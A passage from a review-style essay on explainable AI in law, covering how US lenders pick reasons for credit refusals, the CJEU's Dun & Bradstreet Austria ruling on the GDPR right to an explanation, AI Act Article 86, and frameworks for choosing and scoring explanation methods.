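| Utilisation and delinquencies | 5 | 0.60 | **7** |
| Short history and utilisation | 4 | 0.43 | 4 |

The last column gives the comprehensiveness score used to test text rationales, except that it substitutes the reference's values instead of deleting words. An auditor who used this score would prefer the second notice to the bank's.

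In other cases the Shapley method leads to better advice for the applicant. Suppose she has both a short history and high utilisation, and either one triggers the same single penalty of 8 points. Correcting only one leaves the whole penalty in place, so a ranking by individual corrections scores both factors at zero and omits them. The Shapley method includes both, at 4 points each, and correcting both removes the 8 points. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement rule, but they argue that a lender that divides joint effects needs to justify doing so by the purposes of the notice rather than by the mathematical neatness of Shapley values.

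The law also leaves "principal reason" ambiguous. It could mean the factor most responsible for the refusal or the factor whose correction would help the applicant most. In a traditional scorecard these are the same, because each factor has its own points and correcting it recovers exactly those points. They can differ when a model lets factors interact, which is a large part of what lenders gain from machine learning. The CFPB's two examples of acceptable methods both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average, which presupposes that each factor has its own score.

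The first step of the procedure also affects the order of the reasons. If the bank grouped short history and utilisation into one factor called "use of credit", that factor would contribute 4 and come first in the notice, even though the model, the applicant and the method would be the same.

### The reference applicant

The reasons also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. The CFPB accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the passing mark, a comparison with all applicants, or any other method that gives substantially similar results to either. The following invented scorecard, on which more points are better, shows that the two comparisons can produce different reasons. The gap between the applicant and each average is in brackets.

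| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 32 (12) | 30 (10) |
| Utilisation | 15 | 20 (5) | 22 (7) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 12 (2) | 21 (11) |

A denied applicant's main problem may be her payment record when she is compared with people who were barely approved, but her short credit history when she is compared with all applicants. People with histories almost as short get loans, so the comparison with all applicants might persuade her to wait several years when paying her bills on time would have been enough.

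Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cut-off. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and people who barely passed show what approval required. Nair and colleagues discuss several references, including the point on the cut-off closest to the applicant, but their illustration uses a profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. That is a much stronger application than the lender requires, and it may not describe a real person, since few people do that well on every predictor.

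The applicant may be unable to reach the closest point on the cut-off, which is also the drawback of the smallest counterfactual change. A lender might do better to choose among real applicants who narrowly passed and had circumstances similar to hers.

These choices give lenders considerable room to decide which true reasons to disclose. Shanklin and colleagues cite earlier work warning that companies can exploit such ambiguity to select explanations that are hard to contest. A lender could comply with the accuracy rule and still consistently choose reasons applicants can't dispute, such as the length of their credit history, and an applicant who sees only one letter would have no way to notice the pattern.

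### Supervisors as an audience

A bank supervisor could notice it because she can ask for the model, the method and thousands of notices. She also has questions about the model as a whole, such as whether it will still predict defaults in a recession.

Banks already have to answer such questions under guidance on model risk management, which concerns the losses and legal breaches that a faulty model can cause. Burlingham, in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections*, a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin, reports that the federal banking agencies have revised this guidance to be more flexible and based on principles. Flexibility makes sense because no tool was best at every task in the FinRegLab results, so prescribing one would have been a mistake. It also leaves individual examiners with more responsibility for judging whether a bank's explanation method suits its purpose.

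Shanklin and colleagues want people who evaluate explanations to report what choices they made and why. For an adverse action notice, a bank could record which reference it used, how it grouped the features and how it divided joint effects. An examiner could then change one of these choices and see how many applicants would have received different reasons. If half of them would have, the bank should have a good argument for its choice.

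Blattner and colleagues mention discrimination stress testing, a way to examine a model without explaining it. The lender or regulator can run the model on simulated groups of applicants before anyone uses it. This resembles the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues want from hospitals.

The same approach would work on the notices. An examiner could take the files of applicants whom the model approves, insert into each file one error that causes a refusal, and count how often the notice names the factor with the error. This would directly test whether the choice of reasons helps people correct mistakes. It would need no volunteers and no agreement on which faithfulness score is right. The bank's procedure would fail on the applicant with the misreported utilisation, because both of the reasons it selects point her to correct entries.

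## The European right to an explanation: Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the AI Act

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law, so it applies well beyond credit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to automated decisions ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this entitles people to an explanation of their own case or only to general information about the system. The EU's highest court ruled on the question in February 2025, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

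### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had turned down a customer, identified only as CK, because Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, had rated her by automated means as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

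Dun & Bradstreet had given CK only a score and a statement that its calculation gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how the score had been produced. The decision became final, but the company gave her no further information, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough.

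CK went to court again. The Administrative Court in Vienna now had to work out exactly what the company owed her, so it appointed an expert, who listed four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

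The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether the company's account was true. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a contract for €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice, among other things, what makes information "meaningful", whether CK must be able to verify it, and what happens when it contains trade secrets or other people's data. The Court of Justice interprets EU law but leaves the national court to decide the dispute.

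### What the Court requires

The Court held that the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. The controller, the organisation responsible for processing the data (here Dun & Bradstreet), must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form.

The Court derived this mostly from the purpose of the right. Another article of the GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. Someone who doesn't know the reasons for a decision can't do either properly, so the information has to be good enough to let them do both.

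Disclosing the algorithm is therefore not enough. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The expert's list could therefore have given CK more information than she could use and still left her without an explanation. A controller also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The CFPB took the same position in a 2022 circular, which has since been withdrawn.

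The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use the term, and it offered the idea as an option for this kind of profiling.

The judgment contains no checklist, but its reasoning supports five conditions that an explanation could pass or fail:

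1. It describes the procedure that actually produced the decision.
2. It lets the person understand which of her data the system used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, adds "and how".
3. It explains the result in her case as well as the general mechanism.
4. It is concise and intelligible to her.
5. It gives her enough to state her view and contest the decision.

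The first condition legally requires faithfulness, so a letter that misdescribes the model fails it, however convincing the letter is. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was concise but met hardly any of the other conditions, and it did not even fit the refusal. The Court held that if the score CK received differed from the profile behind the refusal, the company would have to explain how it arrived at that profile.

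The third condition casts doubt on some earlier national rulings. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required companies to disclose only aggregate weights (how much each factor counts across all cases), and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. But a model might give income half the overall weight and still refuse a particular person because of her credit history, and it is hard to see how aggregate weights alone could explain that refusal.

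### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a credit agency uses this rule, with invented numbers. Everyone starts with 60 points and needs 55 for a phone contract. An applicant loses 5 points for having moved house in the past year and 5 for having an unpaid bill. Someone with both loses another 10, because the agency suspects that she moved to escape her debts. Applicants under 25 also lose 5 points.

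A 40-year-old woman who moved in the spring has an unpaid bill on file, so she scores 40 and the operator refuses her. In fact she paid the bill, but nobody updated the record. The agency could send her any of these:

- **A Shapley list**, which compares her with a 40-year-old who has neither problem: "Recent move −10, unpaid bill −10, age 0."
- **A counterfactual**: "Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 55 and the operator would have accepted you."
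- **A plain statement of the rule**, as above, with her own data filled in.

| Explanation | Can she understand the decision? | Can she contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley list | Partly. She sees which data the agency used, but not the extra penalty for the combination. | She can dispute the bill, but the list makes this look pointless. |
| Counterfactual | Partly. She knows one change that would have reversed the decision, but not what else the agency used. | She can dispute the bill and knows that this would be enough. She can't challenge the rule. |
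| Plain statement | Yes. | She can dispute the bill, work out the effect and challenge the extra penalty. |

Correcting the bill would take her from 40 points to 55 because it also removes the extra penalty. The Shapley list names the entry that is wrong, but it splits the joint effect in two, like the US bank's procedure. She would naturally add only 10 points to her 40 and see no point in correcting the bill, since she would still fall short. Few ordinary people would know about the split, and the Court wants explanations that they can understand.

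The counterfactual is the most useful of the three for getting the phone contract, if the agency picks the right one. The agency could have told her just as truthfully that she would have been accepted if she had not moved, but that would have led her to wait a few months without ever looking at the bill. A single counterfactual also leaves out that the agency takes her age into account, so on its own it probably fails the second condition.

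The agency could fix both problems by stating, for every item it used, how changing it would have affected her score. She would have scored 55 without the move and also 55 without the bill, and no change in her age would have helped. This seems the better reading of the Court's suggestion, which refers to variation in "the personal data taken into account" in general. This approach also keeps most of the formula confidential. With hundreds of items, the list would become too long, and the agency would again have to choose which changes to report.

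A plain statement works best here because the whole rule fits into a few sentences. A large neural network has no such rule, and a full description of its steps would fail the test of conciseness. Any short statement about it is therefore a summary, which may not be faithful. Lenders can avoid this problem by using simpler models, and Górski cites research in which banks tended to do so when the simpler model was accurate enough.

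Even the plain statement doesn't show whether the prediction was wrong. It explains only the agency's procedure, and the applicant might still have paid every month. She can use it to challenge a false entry or an unreasonable rule. To show that she is a good customer, she needs her own evidence, such as bank statements, and someone at the company who is willing to look at it. The GDPR requires human intervention on request for many automated decisions, including those necessary for a contract.

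### Checking an explanation from an opponent

CK wanted grounds to challenge Dun & Bradstreet's assessment of her, while the company wanted to protect its formula. Only the company knew how the score worked, and it chose what to tell her. By contrast, a developer who asks why her own model failed has good reason to want a true answer.

This matters because, like a US lender, the agency in the example can choose among several true explanations. It can, for instance, mention the move and leave out the bill. Whoever controls both the model and the explanation method can even manipulate explanations to hide what the model does.

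The Vienna court argued that if people can't check the information they are given, any controller could get away with giving them false information, and the right would be worthless. The expert asked for other people's scores to make this check possible.

The Court of Justice of the European Union requires a true account of the procedure, but it did not say that the account must contain enough for the recipient to verify it. It pointed instead to a separate part of the right of access, which lets people see their own data and check that they are correct. The applicant in the example could use this to find the wrong entry about the bill, but not to check whether the agency had described its rule honestly.

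How much she can check herself depends on the kind of explanation. A counterfactual makes a prediction that she may be able to test. If she gets the record corrected, reapplies with otherwise identical data and is still refused, either the explanation was false or the agency has changed its model. A plain rule lets her recalculate her score. But almost nothing that happens to her could contradict a Shapley list, because it describes an average over many hypothetical applicants.

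Anything further requires help from someone with access to the model, which the Court's answer on trade secrets makes possible. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert requested. Austria had a law that ruled out access, as a general rule, wherever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow this.

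A judge who had the formula could have an expert delete the unpaid bill, rerun the calculation and check whether the agency's explanation was true. The person would not need to see the formula. But the Court created this procedure to settle what the person may see, and it did not order anyone to test the explanation. Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their work, so they could run such tests without waiting for a dispute over secrecy.

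In Bovens's terms, this is a much stronger forum than a letter to the applicant, because courts and authorities can compel answers. The process is also slow, and few people would go through it over a phone contract. CK won her final decision in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. The case then went back to Vienna.

On 19 March 2026, the Court ruled that companies may refuse a request for personal data if the person's only aim is to claim compensation for a breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*. This should not affect people who want to understand a decision against them, although companies may now challenge people's motives more often.

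### Article 86 and the credit directive

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, which leaves a gap if an employee approves each refusal. The Court had narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, by ruling that a score can itself count as the automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Two newer laws cover decisions with more human involvement: Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive.

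| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A person subject to an automated decision | A person affected by a decision that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | A consumer whose creditworthiness a lender assesses |
| Which decisions | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on the output of a listed high-risk AI system, with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data |
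| What she gets | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and its significance and effects on the decision |
| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer | The lender |

Article 86 covers the decision as well as the model's part in it. A bank that refuses someone after an interview and an AI score would have to explain what part the score played and what else mattered. An applicant could learn more about the decision from this than from a perfect account of the score. But the article doesn't mention the logic of the system, so a bank might try to give only a vague description of it.

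It is also unclear who would have owed CK an explanation under Article 86. The duty falls on the deployer, which is the organisation using the system "under its authority", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The phone operator made the decision, but Dun & Bradstreet may have been the one using the system. If so, neither company clearly fits the article, which is written as if the deployer makes the decision.

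Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because the directive already covers it. This is plausible for ordinary consumer loans, but Article 86 could still apply to credit checks for contracts the directive does not cover, which probably include monthly phone contracts.

Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date set in *Article 113*. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cobalt, the postponement covers systems that assess creditworthiness. It does not extend to Article 86, which is in Chapter IX of the Act. The postponed rules are all in Chapter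 III, and the Omnibus neither amends Article 86 nor sets a new date for it.

The Omnibus does not settle whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article covers high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the systems listed in an annex of the Act, and that the EU postponed other provisions by name but not Article 86.

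A second rule, which could matter for longer, covers high-risk systems already in service when Chapter III starts to apply. The Act generally binds the companies using them only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Read literally, the rule would let a bank keep using a scoring model from 2025, largely unchanged, and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

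The AI Act leaves the GDPR right in place, so an applicant who wants an explanation in 2026 should start there. The credit directive will help people the GDPR right doesn't cover, because a lender can't avoid the directive by having an employee sign off on the score. But it depends on each member state putting it into national law.

### Explanation or justification

All three laws refer to explanations, and Górski thinks lenders will satisfy them with the wrong kind. He argues that explanation methods serve developers, whereas a consumer needs something she can act on. If a lender just sends her weights or attributions, it formally complies but she learns nothing useful. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction". He cites research in which lawyers saw texts with markings on the passages that most influenced a model's output. The lawyers were used to facts and arguments and did not know how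 to interpret the markings.

His alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how she justifies it. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe what went on in her brain while she considered the case. If she relied on an expert witness, she can't justify the judgment just by saying that the expert decided. Górski likewise wants a bank that relies on a credit score to state the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions it relied on, and to give an argument that the consumer and a supervisor can assess.

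Much of this is convincing, and the Court reached a similar view of raw formulas, although Górski does not discuss its judgment. A justification can also give reasons for a rule, which even a plain statement of the rule lacks. The applicant in the example now knows that a recent move and an unpaid bill together took an extra 10 points off her score, but not why this is reasonable. If the agency had to justify the penalty, it would have to produce evidence that such people pay less often, and she could question that evidence. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and officials accepted the results because a computer had produced them. Even with an accurate account of the scores, the officials would still have had to justify using them.

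The comparison with judges fails in an important respect, however, because a higher court can overturn a judgment if its stated reasons are bad, whatever really moved the judge. Discrediting a bank's stated reasons doesn't change the score, since the model never used them. The consumer could win the argument, apply again and get the same refusal. A defender of Górski's view could answer that the law should force the bank to reconsider whenever its justification fails. That would help, but it wouldn't reveal any unlawful factor that the model relied on and the justification left out.

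Because of the Court's phrase "actually applied", a legally sound and well-argued justification would still fail the first condition if it did not match what the system did. The applicant therefore needs a faithful explanation to find out what to dispute, and a justification to find out whether the agency can defend it. Górski would keep technical explanations, but wants a person at the bank to work from them and present the result in a form that the consumer can act on.

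He also suggests that language models could write the justifications from the applicant's file and the output of explanation methods. This would be cheap, but the justifications could be as plausible and unfaithful as those in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. Górski acknowledges that such models produce false statements and proposes adding logical rules, written by experts, about how the scoring system works. The agency would then have to test those rules against the scoring system, for instance by changing the bill entry and checking that the justification and the score change together.

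## From twelve properties to six: choosing a method by application and audience

The Court of Justice set out what a credit agency's explanation must achieve, but the agency still has to choose a method. A school that buys exam software and an immigration office that uses a model to assess visa applications face the same choice. Researchers have tried to make this choice easier by listing the properties of a good explanation.

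In 2023 Nauta and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate explanations and sorted the tests under twelve properties, whose names all begin with "Co". Fresz and colleagues added five more in 2024, based on legal practice in Europe. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 workshop paper by Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, reduced the seventeen properties to six criteria and linked these to the high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act. The table shows how the paper handled each property, with an asterisk marking the five from 2024.

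| Property | Meaning | Where it went |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation matches what the model does | Faithfulness |
| Completeness | It covers all of the model's reasoning | Faithfulness |
| Confidence | It comes with a statement of how certain it is | Faithfulness |
| Consistency | The same input always gets the same explanation | Robustness |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Robustness |
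| Covariate complexity | The features it mentions are simple | Intuitiveness |
| Compactness | It is short | Intuitiveness |
| Composition | Its presentation is clear | Intuitiveness |
| Coherence | It agrees with what experts already know | Verifiability |
| Contrastivity | It shows why this outcome occurred and not another | Actionability |
| Controllability | The user can interact with it | Actionability |
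| Computations* | Software can produce it in a practical time | Scalability |
| Context | It fits the user's needs | Replaced by the choice of audience |
| Coverage* | It explains one decision or the whole model | Dropped |
| Consilience* | It may need support from other explanation methods | Dropped |
| Constancy* | Someone can store it | Dropped |
| Counterability* | The person has a way to object | Dropped |

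A list of properties is of limited use if nobody can measure them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) collected the automatic tests that researchers have proposed. They read 866 papers in full, kept 362 that introduced a test or a variant of one, and sorted more than 400 tests into 41 groups. They used seven criteria of their own: brevity; plausibility; faithfulness; similar explanations for similar inputs; identical explanations for identical inputs; speed and breadth of use; and whether every input gets an explanation.

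Faithfulness is the property measured most often, with eighteen of the 41 groups measuring it directly and three more in part. Twelve measure plausibility, and only one measures how practical a method is to run. This imbalance is partly harmless, since timing a program is easy and one good test may be enough. But only one group, based on seven papers, concerns whether a person could act on the explanation. Researchers have also used only two of the groups on explanations in ordinary language, the kind that language models produce.

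The most common approach, which appears in 119 papers, compares an explanation with a known right answer. If that answer comes from people who marked the important parts of an image or text, the test mostly measures plausibility. Dembinsky and colleagues left out tests with human participants, so their counts don't show how often researchers study usefulness. But a company that chose its criteria by what software can score would mainly check faithfulness and plausibility.

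### Six criteria and what they are for

Krutský and colleagues define their criteria as follows:

- **Faithfulness**: the explanation represents the model's behaviour correctly.
- **Robustness**: a small change in the input, or a new random seed, does not change the explanation much.
- **Intuitiveness**: a person without expertise can understand it.
- **Verifiability**: an expert can compare it with what she already knows.
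- **Actionability**: it suggests what someone could do to change the output or the model.
- **Scalability**: software can compute it in a practical time, including for large models.

Verifiability is easy to confuse with agreement with what the user already knows. In the pneumonia trial, the heat maps that highlighted patients' bones were verifiable because a doctor could compare them with her knowledge of lungs, and that comparison should have counted against the model. Krutský and colleagues place coherence, or agreement with prior knowledge, under verifiability, although they say it fits only loosely. Scoring the maps on coherence would penalize the explanation for a fault in the model.

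For an affected person, actionability in this sense means recourse, or information that helps her change, correct or contest a decision. Other researchers call an explanation actionable only if it leads its audience to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, which is harder to achieve. An explanation that suggests a sensible action does not meet this definition if nobody takes the action.

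To choose among the criteria, the user of the framework starts from two places. One is the main impact of the AI system:

| Main impact | Examples | Criteria to prioritise |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Medical diagnosis, autonomous driving, detecting forged documents at a border | Robustness, verifiability |
| Surveillance and control | Face recognition, monitoring workers | Intuitiveness |
| Access to rights or resources | Visas, loans, job applications, automated grading | Verifiability, actionability |
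| Influence on behaviour | Recommender systems, chatbots, online election campaigns | Actionability |

The other is the audience, along with its main purpose. Krutský and colleagues call the developer the "provider" and the affected person the "subject".

| Audience | Main purpose | Criteria to prioritise |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Check the decision against expertise | Robustness, verifiability |
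| Affected person | Understand how to change the decision | Intuitiveness, actionability |
| Auditor | Check compliance with regulation | Verifiability, scalability |
| Developer | Improve the model | Actionability, scalability |

An audience can have more than one purpose. For example, a deployer may also want to check compliance, or to improve the model if it has access. Faithfulness applies in every case. The user combines the criteria from both tables and looks for a method that meets as many of them as possible and works with the model and data at hand.

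### A suspected cheat, a refused visa and an audit

Krutský and colleagues work through the example of a school considering software that watches students through a camera during exams and estimates whether they are cheating. Education is a high-risk area under the AI Act, and the researchers decide that the main impact is surveillance, so they select intuitiveness as a criterion. The school, as the deployer, wants to compare the software's decisions with its teachers' experience of catching cheating before adopting it. The researchers therefore add robustness and verifiability, which together with faithfulness brings the total to four criteria.

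If the software uses a single neural network that goes straight from video to verdict, they think the school may be limited to saliency maps. The school should then pick the most robust method that is faithful to the model. If the school can still influence the design, they suggest a two-step model that extracts facial features and then uses them to detect cheating. Counterfactual explanations would work naturally on the second step.

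The two-step design looks much better. If a saliency map highlights a student's eyes, the teacher can't tell whether the model reacted to the student glancing at a neighbour or to a reflection in the student's glasses. With the two-step design, a counterfactual explanation might be that the software would not have flagged the student if she had looked away for less than ten seconds. This explains only the second step, so if the first step misreads the gaze of a student with a squint, the explanation will repeat the error. But she can at least see the behaviour the software attributed to her, and deny it.

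Suppose an immigration office refuses a woman a visa based on a model's output. The decision affects her access to rights, so the explanation should be verifiable and actionable. She is the affected person and wants to know how to change the decision, so it should also be intuitive and, again, actionable. A counterfactual seems to meet all three requirements: "With savings of €4,000 instead of €2,500, you would have received the visa." She can understand it and act on it, and an immigration lawyer can compare it with the published rules.

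Robustness is missing from her list, and she needs it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with a loan. A bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would need $14,000. She plans to raise her income, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. But her age and income will have changed by then, as well as her balance, so a complicated model may reject her again even though the bank's original statement was true. The framework links robustness only to safety and to checking a decision against expertise, not to decisions about access or to the purpose of changing a decision.

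An auditor of the same visa system still needs verifiability and actionability because of the system's impact, and she also needs scalability because she is checking compliance. She could generate counterfactuals for thousands of refusals and look for cases where changing only the applicant's nationality would have reversed the decision. This plan is reasonable, but she can't learn much from one such case about how often nationality decides the outcome, so she needs explanations of the whole model or a way to combine many individual ones. The list of properties leaves out this distinction between explaining a model and explaining a single decision, which Krutský and colleagues treat as separate from their framework.

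A developer who wants to improve the visa system gets exactly the same list as the auditor. The auditor is looking for breaches of the law and the developer perhaps for ways to predict overstays more accurately, so the same explanation is unlikely to suit both. Actionability is on the auditor's list only because the impact table puts it there, which Krutský and colleagues justify by saying that a rejected person should get useful feedback.

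### Where the links come from

The high-risk areas come from the AI Act. Krutský and colleagues supply the four impacts and link them to the criteria, with a few sentences of argument for each link. Most of these arguments are sensible, and a few cite earlier work, but the links are not derived from legal duties or from evidence about what each audience can use. Krutský and colleagues write that their running example shows that non-experts can use the framework, but they worked through the example themselves and did not try the framework on anyone.

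In a trial, two people might well reach different lists for the same system. The exam software monitors students, but it can also cause a student to lose her qualification, which is a matter of access. A school that chose access as the main impact would prioritise robustness, verifiability and actionability, but no longer intuitiveness. Krutský and colleagues note this kind of ambiguity in a footnote on detecting forged documents, which they class under safety although it could also belong under access.

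The properties the framework drops matter too. It omits a route for objections because that belongs to the whole system, not the explanation method. It does, but the Court of Justice derived the right to an explanation largely from the right to contest a decision, so an office that followed the framework could choose an excellent method and still give the visa applicant no way to contest the decision. The framework also treats storage as irrelevant because a computer can save anything. But the office has to actually save the explanation it sent, because an auditor who runs an unstable method again two years later may get a different one. Consulting a second method can also be worthwhile, because methods often disagree about the same model.

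### How a weighted sum hides an unfaithful explanation

The framework also needs a rule for criteria that conflict. Krutský and colleagues suggest choosing the method that meets most of the selected criteria. This rule could be refined by weighting each criterion and adding up the weighted scores. Suppose the immigration office could explain its refusals with either a letter that a language model writes from the applicant's file or a list of feature attributions. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

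| Criterion | Weight | Written letter | Attribution list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Verifiability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Intuitiveness | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Actionability | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.64** | **0.60** |

The letter gets the highest total even though faithfulness has twice the weight of any other criterion. It is clear, easy to check and full of advice, but the advice is about a decision process that the model did not follow. Its high scores for actionability and verifiability have very little value here, because they depend on the explanation being true. Adding the scores treats each criterion as if it were valuable on its own.

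Raising the weight on faithfulness above about 0.43 would reverse this result but would not solve the problem in general. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.5, a completely unfaithful explanation with perfect scores elsewhere gets 0.5, while one that scores 0.8 on faithfulness and 0.1 on everything else gets only 0.45.

A minimum threshold solves this problem. If the office first rejects every method that scores below 0.7 on faithfulness, it will reject the letter, whatever its other merits. It can then use weights to rank the methods that remain. If none remain, the office should not use any of them to explain this model, and may need a simpler model.

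Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, give a good reason to treat faithfulness this way. An effective but incorrect explanation is dangerous because people will act on it, while a correct but ineffective one wastes effort. The letter might persuade the visa applicant to spend a year fixing the wrong thing, whereas the attribution list might leave her puzzled.

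Setting the threshold is harder than stating the rule. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few tests come with a clear standard for a good score, and that the field has no agreed way to combine scores. They suggest comparing an explanation with a naïve or random one, which at least gives a lower limit. Shanklin and colleagues showed that an explanation can pass on sufficiency and fail on comprehensiveness, so the office would also have to say which faithfulness score it used.

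### Scoring methods against the AI Act

A similar problem appears in a published ranking. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten widely used methods on how well they could support explanations under the Act. Unlike Krutský and colleagues, they started from the legal text. A legal expert on the team read the relevant articles and worked out which properties each one requires, in three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Each property *s* gets a legal weight λ, which is 1 if the property is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required. The score of a method for an article is

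S = (1/m) Σ_p [ Σ_s λ_s × score_s / Σ_s λ_s ]

where *p* runs over the *m* categories that the article requires and *s* over the required properties in each. The formula therefore averages within each category and then across categories. Before scoring, the researchers remove methods of the wrong scope, such as those that describe only the whole model when the article calls for an explanation of one decision. This restores the distinction that the visa auditor was missing.

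For the right to an explanation in Article 86, the top three methods were these:

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Simplicity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Anchors looks for a short rule that almost always produces the same decision, such as "if savings are below €3,000 and there is no sponsor, refuse". RuleSHAP also produces rules, but uses Shapley values to choose them. Sovrano and colleagues class stability as mandatory for Article 86 and give Anchors 1 out of 5 for it, the score for lacking the property. Its search involves chance, so an applicant could get different reasons on different days from the same file. Anchors still comes second because its perfect score for brevity makes up for this in the average.

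Requiring at least 3 out of 5 on every mandatory property would eliminate Anchors and leave only SHAP and RuleSHAP. It would also eliminate DiCE, which generates counterfactuals and gets 1 for stability as well. That would be a loss, because the Court of Justice suggested much the same kind of explanation. The office might do better to fix the random seed, so that the same file always gets the same explanation, and then test whether applicants with similar files get similar explanations.

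SHAP ranks first for all three groups of articles that Sovrano and colleagues examined. They say that explanations under Article 86 should let people exercise rights such as contesting the decision, but none of their properties measures whether an explanation helps people do that. SHAP might do badly on such a measure, because the list of Shapley values for the refused phone customer made correcting her bill look pointless.

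The numbers are also less precise than their two decimal places imply. ChatGPT proposed the initial scores from 1 to 5, and the researchers then revised all of them after reviewing the literature. The scores are meaningful only relative to the other methods in the set. When the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, the rankings within each category held. They did not report a similar test of the scores, which are probably less certain than the weights. They present the results as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

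The two frameworks differ on what a person affected by a decision needs. Sovrano and colleagues require robustness and leave out actionability, and Krutský and colleagues mostly do the reverse, although the visa applicant needs both.

### Testing the parts separately

Sokol and Vogt argue that each part of an explanation system needs its own test, instead of a single score for the whole method, because the parts have different jobs. An algorithm extracts information from the model, a letter or chart presents it, and some form of communication delivers it and deals with questions. Software engineers similarly test components alone, then in combination, then as a complete program, and finally with its intended users.

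For the visa refusal, the office would first change the applicant's savings to €4,000 in the file and check that the model approves her. It would then test whether applicants understand the sentence about savings, and whether they can get an answer when they write back. If applicants make bad decisions afterwards, the office can find out whether the algorithm, the wording or the correspondence caused the problem. The approach also allows for objections, because Sokol and Vogt see explaining as an exchange between people, not a property of a document. They note that few methods exist for evaluating this exchange.

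Their approach does not prescribe a procedure, so two offices could follow it and test different things. They also propose that a new algorithm for a familiar kind of explanation, such as counterfactuals, would need only technical tests, because researchers have already studied that kind of explanation with people. This seems too lenient, since they also warn that results with users often do not carry over to a new setting. Evidence that online volunteers understand counterfactuals about loans is weak support for using them with visa applicants, who may be reading in a second language.

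### Explanation cards

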